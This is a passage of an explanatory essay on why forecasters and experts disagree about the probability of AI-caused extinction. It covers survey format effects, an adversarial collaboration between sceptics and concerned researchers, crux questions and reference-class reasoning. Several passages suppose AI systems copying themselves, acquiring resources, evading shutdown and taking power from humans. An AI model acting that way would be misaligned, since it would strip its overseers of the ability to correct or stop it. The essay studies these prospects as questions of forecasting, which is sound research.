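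Rewording the question therefore changed the median or mean answer by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the spread of answers to a single wording. But respondents who read the same wording could still have had different ideas of what counts as "severe disempowerment", so they may have been answering different questions.

### Percentages and odds

Changing the format of the answer can have a much larger effect. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

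The organisers then went back to the same group with a list of ten events and their odds. It included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents now had to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

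For AI, that is a drop by a factor of 600,000. Extinction caused by AI is 6,000 times as probable as a person's death by lightning on the first answer, and a hundredth as probable on the second. Only evidence with a Bayes factor of about 600,000 against extinction would justify that change, and the list's statistics about lightning are not evidence about AI. So at least one of the two answers was not what these people would believe on reflection.

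It is less clear which answer to discard. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger suggests that many people who give a small percentage don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. People who think in whole percentages have few ways to say "very unlikely", so the list may have helped them express what they already thought. Karger retells an exchange in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

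But the list may also have lowered the answers. When the researchers removed the rarest events, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They apparently meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", so their figure depended on which events the researchers had listed. The experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed separating the two by giving one group percentages with rare examples (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds with common ones (1 in 6 for the roll of a die).

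Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then raised her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can use questions like this to test which format gives the most accurate answers, and Karger reports early signs, from a few hundred people, that some formats do better than others. He acknowledges that the best format for bee stings may not be the best for AI, because there are records of deaths from stings but none of extinctions caused by AI.

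### Whether experts are as easily moved

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion of its announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups than in the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since both groups would be less affected than the public even if the change of format lowered the superforecasters' figures by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000.

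Those factors are invented, but they show how much the missing experiment could change the comparison. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1,000 gives about 1 in 260,000, and dividing the experts' 3% by 10,000 gives about 1 in 330,000. The well-known gap between the two groups would mostly disappear, with the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a larger factor than the experts', the gap would grow.

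Grace and colleagues doubt that further examples of risks would drastically lower the figures in their sample, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about its risks.

Surveys of AI researchers show directly that question format affects their forecasts of dates. In the 2023 survey, half of them gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats describe the same curve of probability over time. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 round of the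 survey, reports similar effects in every forecasting question and in the pilot studies.

The researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which should happen at about the same time as machines become able to do every task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Other differences between the questions may explain some of that gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and respondents asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs. Even so, a 69-year gap between such similar events suggests that many of the researchers had no settled forecast and made one up to fit the question.

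### Zeros and very small numbers

Estimates near zero are especially hard to interpret. Answers of exactly zero, most of which presumably mean "very small", also distort combined forecasts. Because the answers differ by many powers of ten, analysts often combine them using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n estimates. The geometric mean of 1% and 0.01% is 0.1%. If a third forecaster answers zero, the mean falls to zero. If she meant one in a million, it should be 0.01%, and if she meant one in a trillion, it should be 0.0001%.

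*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves zeros out of its averages of the tournament forecasts. This makes the calculation possible, but it drops the most sceptical participants and so raises the result. A median avoids the problem because it stays the same whether the lowest answer is zero or one in a billion.

The superforecasters' nonzero answers for 2100 span many powers of ten, and it seems unlikely that they had evidence fine enough to tell one in a million from one in a hundred billion. According to Karger, most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. For 2030, even the AI experts' answers spanned about ten powers of ten, far more than their answers for 2100. When the deadline is nearer, more people want to answer "almost certainly not", and each of them has to decide how small a probability that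 means.

The huge ratios therefore exaggerate the disagreement among people at the low end, most of whom would act the same way. The differences can still matter in a cost-benefit calculation. With a world population of 8 billion, a risk of one in a million corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, and a risk of one in a hundred billion to less than 0.1. But an analyst who uses such figures is relying on digits that the forecasters may have chosen almost arbitrarily. None of this helps explain the gap between 0.1% and 30%, because people can understand probabilities of that size without any experience of very rare events.

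### Whether people repeat their own figures

Researchers could measure how stable the estimates are by asking the same people the same question some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Suppose each answer, on a scale of powers of ten, is the sum of a stable opinion and random noise. Let r be the share of the variance between people's answers that comes from their stable opinions. If both parts are normally distributed, two people whose first answers differ by D powers of ten will differ on average by r × D when asked again. A hundredfold gap (D = 2) shrinks to tenfold if r = 0.5, but only to about 63-fold if r = 0.9. This noise has little effect on the medians of large groups, because the errors mostly cancel out.

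Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, which is some evidence that r is high among people who have thought about the question. But they knew what they had said before and had defended it to their team, so their later answers were not an independent second measurement.

The surveys show only how stable the group's answers are. Between 2022 and 2023, the medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%, and the width of the middle half of the answers didn't change either. Individuals could have moved in opposite directions without affecting these figures, and most of the 2023 respondents were new. But the mean for an "extremely bad" impact fell from 14% to 9% over the same period.

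Kauk ran a proper repetition with language models as the respondents, putting the first of the extinction questions to 241 models five times each. About 54% of the variation in single answers came from consistent differences between models and their settings, and the rest from differences between runs. We can't infer r for people from this. The models' answers were close together, mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%, so a little noise made up a large share of the total variation.

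### How much of the gap this could explain

Wording could account for most of the difference between two figures quoted in the news, since one person may mean extinction within a decade and another any permanent loss of human potential, at any time. The researcher in the worked example gave answers that differed by a factor of almost 90 without changing her mind. But wording can't account for much of the spread among survey respondents who read the same sentence, and still less of the spread in the tournament, which had pages of definitions.

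Question format and noise in the answers are harder to rule out. They may well explain why one superforecaster writes one in a million and another writes one in a billion, and nobody yet knows how much another format would change the groups' medians. They much less plausibly explain why one person expects a catastrophe and another thinks it extremely unlikely. Those two people would disagree even without numbers, and tournament participants with high and low forecasts supported them with different arguments about AI.

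Unstable answers are only weak evidence that the question itself is indeterminate. A person who gives 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another may have no definite credence, but the evidence could still support a definite probability that she has never worked out.

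## What exchanging evidence and arguments achieved

Two people who understand a question the same way may still answer it differently because one knows something the other doesn't. That kind of disagreement should shrink once they tell each other what they know.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Severin Field looked for such gaps in knowledge with the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from general machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

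Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

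Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism fits that explanation, but people may have learned about the research because they were already worried. The same may be true of the survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk and gave higher figures. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are presumably more likely to believe in astrology, but few would conclude that learning the terms would convince everyone else.

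The sample makes this problem worse. Fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many probably chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Even a small group with such extreme answers could produce much of a weak correlation.

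The survey also included an experiment that avoids the problem of direction. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Respondents spent less than five minutes on a text, and only 87, about 22 per text, reached the last third of the survey. The experiment could have detected only a very large effect, and few people would expect five minutes of reading to have one.

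### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to discuss their disagreements in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

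The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

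An "existential catastrophe" here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This narrow definition excludes a future in which AI systems hold all the power while billions of people live comfortably.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI and the future by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

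| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

This modest convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four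 lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The organisers had no comparison group that made forecasts without talking to the other side, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed without the discussions.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for the best arguments on each side, to test whether the superforecasters had never understood the case for AI risk, as some readers suspected after the 2022 tournament. The two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for high risk are mostly theoretical. As reasons for concern, both mentioned the speed of progress, the commercial pressure on developers, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people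 want).

The concerned participants had written that survival would also require many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this argument out when they described the concerned view. The omission could matter a great deal. Six independent steps with a 50% chance each have a 1.6% chance of all happening, so a forecaster would give that probability to either catastrophe or safety, depending on which one they think requires six such steps.

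Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the concerned were not, and some people thought the other side had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument without having the experience that makes it convincing. Participants could not gain in eighty hours what others had learned from years of training AI systems, or from years of making forecasts and finding out which ones failed. The project is good evidence that the sceptics and the concerned knew each other's main arguments, but weaker evidence that they had the same information.

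### What learning an answer is worth

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case they could wait and see who was right. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 questions that might be cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on a few. For each question they forecast, they estimated the probability of a "yes" by 2030 and of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes.

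Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down by 2030, and if they do, she will raise her 20% to 28%. This determines what she must think if they don't, because her present 20% has to be the weighted average of the two possibilities:

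(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

The value of the answer is the average reduction in her uncertainty. The published figure for Alice can be reproduced using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, because nothing is then left to learn, and it is highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation for Alice is:

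- Uncertainty now: H(0.20) = 0.2173.
- Average uncertainty after the answer: 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.2128.
- Value of information: 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173 of her uncertainty, so this question is worth about 2% of the maximum. Its value is low because the answer would move her to either 28% or 16%, and either way she would still be almost as unsure about the catastrophe as before.

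The concerned group's highest-ranked questions had about this value. When the organisers instead picked the most valuable question for each participant, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Questions about some events that people often discuss, including faster economic growth in the United States and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, had no value for the median participant in either group.

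The table gives the groups' median forecasts for several events by 2030. "Risk" is the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens. For comparison, the groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
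| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

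A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure the concerned more than anything else in the table, but it wouldn't affect the sceptics at all. Some sceptics expected people to solve alignment, but as a group they gave theoretical arguments less weight than the concerned did, and trusted the alignment experts who would judge such a solution less. For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The organisers think this is mainly because participants would infer that something important had come to light. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help to locate the disagreement, because it doesn't specify what the important thing would be.

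### Why no question closed the gap

A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. In an example of a nearly perfect crux, Bob puts the risk of extinction at 40% and Carol puts it at 1%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They differ because Bob gives the growth a 44% chance and Carol gives it 1%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will almost agree on the risk.

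The participants found nothing like this. The best question was about whether AI could replicate and evade shutdown, which organisations such as METR (then called ARC Evals) test for. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

Arithmetic explains some of this. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Low estimates therefore keep expected changes small, however open-minded the person is. The sceptics didn't expect a worrying result from the evaluators, but the median sceptic would raise the estimate tenfold after seeing one. About two and a half pieces of evidence that strong would take someone from 0.1% to 25%.

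The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising events happened together, and the effects can't just be added up, because the events are related. Ten surprises might close most of the gap, or only a little more of it than one would. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. A concerned participant who read that an AI had resisted being shut down might imagine a struggle with a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualified.

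The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single decisive crux, because they would already disagree less if they had one. This doesn't follow, because people can disagree about the crux itself, as Bob and Carol do. But the paid participants had searched for eight weeks with help, so they had a fair chance of finding a question as good as Bob and Carol's if one existed. The most valuable question for the concerned group was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, which suggests that much of the useful evidence will arrive late.

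### The next century and the next thousand years

The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. So doubt that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 doesn't explain why these sceptics thought the risk was low.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over them as humans now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long period in which AI could do most mental work but people still ran the world. They also thought that AI was less likely to develop deadly goals, that killing everyone would remain difficult,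 and that society would respond better to the danger.

When the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, the median estimates were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. These harms included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. By contrast, the two groups' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160.

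This change in the question combined a longer period with a broader set of outcomes. To help separate the two, another question asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned 32%. Allowing for survivors therefore reduced the ratio between the groups to about 30 but left a large gap, so much of the later agreement probably came from the longer period. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2% would fall before 2100.

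This might mean that the dispute is largely about timing, and therefore about facts. A less encouraging reading is that 30% and 40% are the sort of figures people give when they have no idea what will happen in a thousand years. Many participants in both groups stressed how uncertain such forecasts are.

### Different views of how the world works

The last hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Both observations are true, and each side already knew of the other's. They disagreed about which is the better guide to AI, and people who start from such different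 places can still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted demonstrations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation, which is that the concerned rely on theory because they expect the future to break with the past and have to explain why, whereas the sceptics can cite the past as evidence. If so, the concerned might be as suspicious of long arguments as anyone else on other subjects. The institute lists this as an open question.

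All of these results come from 22 people, whom the organisers chose for holding strongly opposed views and explaining them well, so they don't represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. All the concerned participants were domain experts, but only two of the sceptics were, so it is hard to separate the effect of people's opinions from that of their professions. The project provides little evidence about disputes between AI specialists, such as the one between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The small number of participants also makes the ranking of most of the cruxes uncertain, though less so for the highest-ranked ones.

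### How often other opponents change their minds

The lack of movement would be more informative if opponents in other fields usually came to agree. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and other behavioural research. Unlike the participants in the AI project, these scholars had run new studies together, so they had new data to argue about.

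About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, typically that they had learned each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

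These figures probably overstate how often such projects change minds. Nobody who had abandoned a project responded, and the scholars described their own open-mindedness from memory. The comparison with AI risk is also inexact, because "we moved towards the middle" could describe a change of any size. By that standard, some of the AI risk participants changed their minds too, since most revised their figures at least slightly.

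Still, the comparison weakens the argument that a question can't have a correct answer if intelligent people debate it for eight weeks and barely change their views. Researchers also barely change their views on questions that experiments can address, such as whether people remember more after moving their eyes from side to side. Stubbornness, pride and inconclusive data are enough to explain that. One arbiter who had overseen several projects said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results hadn't justified doing so.

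Designing a fair test is also difficult. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem for theories of consciousness. When theories are very different, an experiment usually tests one of them more directly than the others, whose supporters need extra assumptions to make any prediction. If the opponents insist on a test that applies to every theory, they may end up with one that isn't central to any of them. The participants debating AI risk faced much the same choice. The questions that mattered most to one side hardly mattered to the other, and even the most helpful question brought the two sides only slightly closer.

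### Mapping arguments made in public

Researchers can also find out where people disagree by comparing the arguments they have already made. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They used large language models to break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

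The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They also added premises that speakers had apparently relied on but not stated. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%, the models judged that one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. In the rest, the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right.

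For each pair of conflicting arguments, the models looked for the premises in dispute. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on another one. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. They also differ on whether the long history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. If they agreed about gradual improvement, four of their other disagreements would disappear.

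Across all the pairs, the average shares were:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The second column gives the baseline we would expect if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as this baseline, and about facts only half as often. Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so, which fits other evidence that wording explains only part of the dispute.

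Even 19% probably overstates how often one speaker lacked information the other had. For example, the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy over countermeasures counts as factual, but both know the history and disagree about whether it applies to AI, which more information would not settle.

The small share of value judgements is some evidence that the two sides mostly want the same things. A method based on transcripts could miss values because people often don't state them, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements in the whole collection. But the same method found many more clashes over values in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a good relationship. Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had months to bring up their values and still disagreed mainly about what would happen.

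The method has other weaknesses. Podcast guests are trying to persuade an audience, so the arguments they give may not be the reasons for their beliefs. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later decisions about which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

The most important gap is that none of the five types covers how strongly a person believes a premise. Two people can accept all the same premises and still give 1% and 20%, because one finds the argument much more convincing. They would produce no clash. If the difference did come out, it would probably look like a disagreement about a forecast, such as whether progress will be gradual. Some of the 25.7% may therefore come from different priors or different standards of evidence.

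### What could still explain the disagreement

These studies make it unlikely that the most committed sceptics and the most worried experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Many researchers who have never followed the debate may still disagree for that reason, and Field's respondents seem to include plenty of them. Different values also seem to be a minor cause of the differences in probability estimates, though they may matter more in disputes about policy.

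Error could still explain why participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed. They could describe the opposing arguments, but they may have judged them badly. A superforecaster with a reputation for resisting alarm and a safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real both have reasons not to change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues mention such motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, and their study couldn't rule it out.

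The remaining disagreement is also consistent with the question being indeterminate. If today's evidence leaves open every probability from 0.1% to 30%, two careful groups could argue for eight weeks, find no mistakes, and end up at 0.12% and 20%. They could also end up there if the evidence supports 3% and neither group can see why.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann narrows the possible explanations a little. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people with the same priors can't go on disagreeing once their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The participants knew one another's probabilities, but they may not have trusted one another's reasoning, and some may have reasoned badly. If neither explains the gap, they must have started from different priors.

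## Different starting assumptions

Two people with different priors can share all their evidence, reason from it without error, and still give different probabilities. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Suppose one sceptic and one concerned researcher give exactly those probabilities, and the whole difference comes from their priors.

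### What shared evidence does to the gap

Expressed as odds, 0.12% is about 0.0012 and 20% is 0.25, so the researcher's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's. If they both learn something with a Bayes factor of 10, and agree that this is its weight, their odds rise to 0.012 and 2.5. Their credences become about 1.2% and 71%. The ratio of their odds is still 208, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Other Bayes factors have these effects:

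| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Researcher | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring evidence) | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

The two people's percentages move far apart and then come together, although they agree throughout on how strong the evidence is. The gap is widest at a Bayes factor of about 58, when the sceptic is at 6.5% and the researcher at 93.5%.

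Real forecasters often disagree about the Bayes factor too. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic they call Blake, who started at 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who started at 22.9%. If evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could replicate and evade shutdown, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. These answers imply Bayes factors of about 1.1 and 1.5, so the discovery would widen the gap between them in both percentage points and odds.

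Some of the concerned participants disagreed even about whether the finding would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One would have added ten percentage points, because the finding would mean dangerous AI was closer. Another would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour, and a third couldn't work out which effect was larger. A person's starting assumptions therefore include what they would expect to see before a catastrophe, as well as how likely they think one is.

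### Which past cases count

The obvious way to choose a prior is to look up how often similar things have happened. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular 22-year-old nurse will crash her van this year can use the accident rate for people her age, for nurses or for vans. These rates will differ. A group matching all three descriptions would fit her better, but it might contain only six drivers and no accidents. The group of past cases that supplies the rate is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference-class problem.

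Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that offers any guidance, not just those that define probability as frequency. A person who says that probabilities are only credences can avoid it by accepting any credences that obey the rules of probability. But if she adds that credences should match known frequencies, she has to say which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that treating probabilities as credences doesn't solve the problem, because people still need to know which objective facts should constrain their credences.

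The sceptics favoured the long record of gradual change and of new technologies that didn't end humanity. Even that record gives different estimates depending on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for such cases, says that if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance of it happening in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so if each century is a trial, the estimated chance of extinction in the next one is 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. If the trials are instead 50 world-changing technologies, none of which killed everyone, the estimate for the next one is 1/52, or about 2%.

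Those concerned about AI risk preferred cases in which a more capable species met less capable ones. By the usual counts, Australia and the Americas lost more than 70% of their large mammal genera around or after the time humans arrived. Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about a fifth. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate. Blake would also have included pests, since people kill cockroaches in their homes but no society has tried to kill them all. Some of those concerned replied that an AI could cause human extinction as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources.

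Neither class is a close match for AI. People choose which AI systems to build and how to train them, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. Nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone, so some philosophers think the record of harmless technologies is weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* listed several things that have never existed, including AI more capable than people, very deadly technology that is easy to copy, and supply chains that could run without any human workers. A sceptic can read that list as evidence that such things are hard to bring about, while a concerned reader can object that the historical record contains no test of what would happen if they were.

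More data would help an insurer, who makes predictions about many individuals at once. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for predictions like these, but they can't solve it for one individual case. An AI-caused catastrophe is one such case, and no past case shares its relevant features.

### Counting the possibilities

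If no past cases are suitable, a person might start with the principle of indifference, which is to give possibilities the same probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. This would produce a single correct prior if there were a single correct list of possibilities.

Both sides of the adversarial collaboration used something like this principle when they discussed what an advanced AI would want. Sceptics argued that the range of possible goals is enormous and that eradicating humans would help with only a small portion of them. Concerned participants argued that it would help with most of them, because humans might threaten an AI's control of resources. One sceptic listed attitudes an AI might take towards people, from benevolence through indifference to hatred, and estimated a 15% chance that it would seek their extinction. He would presumably have found it harder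 to reach 15% from a list of particular goals that don't involve people, such as proving theorems or making steel.

The trouble also arises with simple quantities. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

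The philosopher Roger White defended indifference principles in 2010, but Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013) that the defence fails. Without a principle of this kind, Bayesianism requires only that credences obey the rules of probability and that people update them by Bayes' rule. The sceptic's 0.12% and the researcher's 20% can both meet these requirements.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

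Whether anything further narrows the choice is the subject of a long debate in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and rational belief. The two positions are:

- Uniqueness: for every body of evidence and every claim, there is exactly one rational attitude to that claim for someone who has that evidence and no more.
- Permissivism: for at least one body of evidence and one claim, more than one attitude is rational.

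White defended the first position in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). As *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* notes, he took the thesis from Richard Feldman, although Feldman's wording was "at most one" rational attitude, not "exactly one". The difference matters if no p(doom) is rational, because that would refute the "exactly one" version without supporting permissivism. If uniqueness is true, perfectly rational people with the same total evidence have the same credences, so they can't have the different priors that would exempt them from Aumann's theorem.

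A single case in which people reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence would be enough to establish permissivism. The philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested divided juries as an example, since a split in a hard case doesn't seem to show that any juror is unreasonable. But even if jurors can reasonably disagree in some trials, it doesn't follow that experts with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about AI risk.

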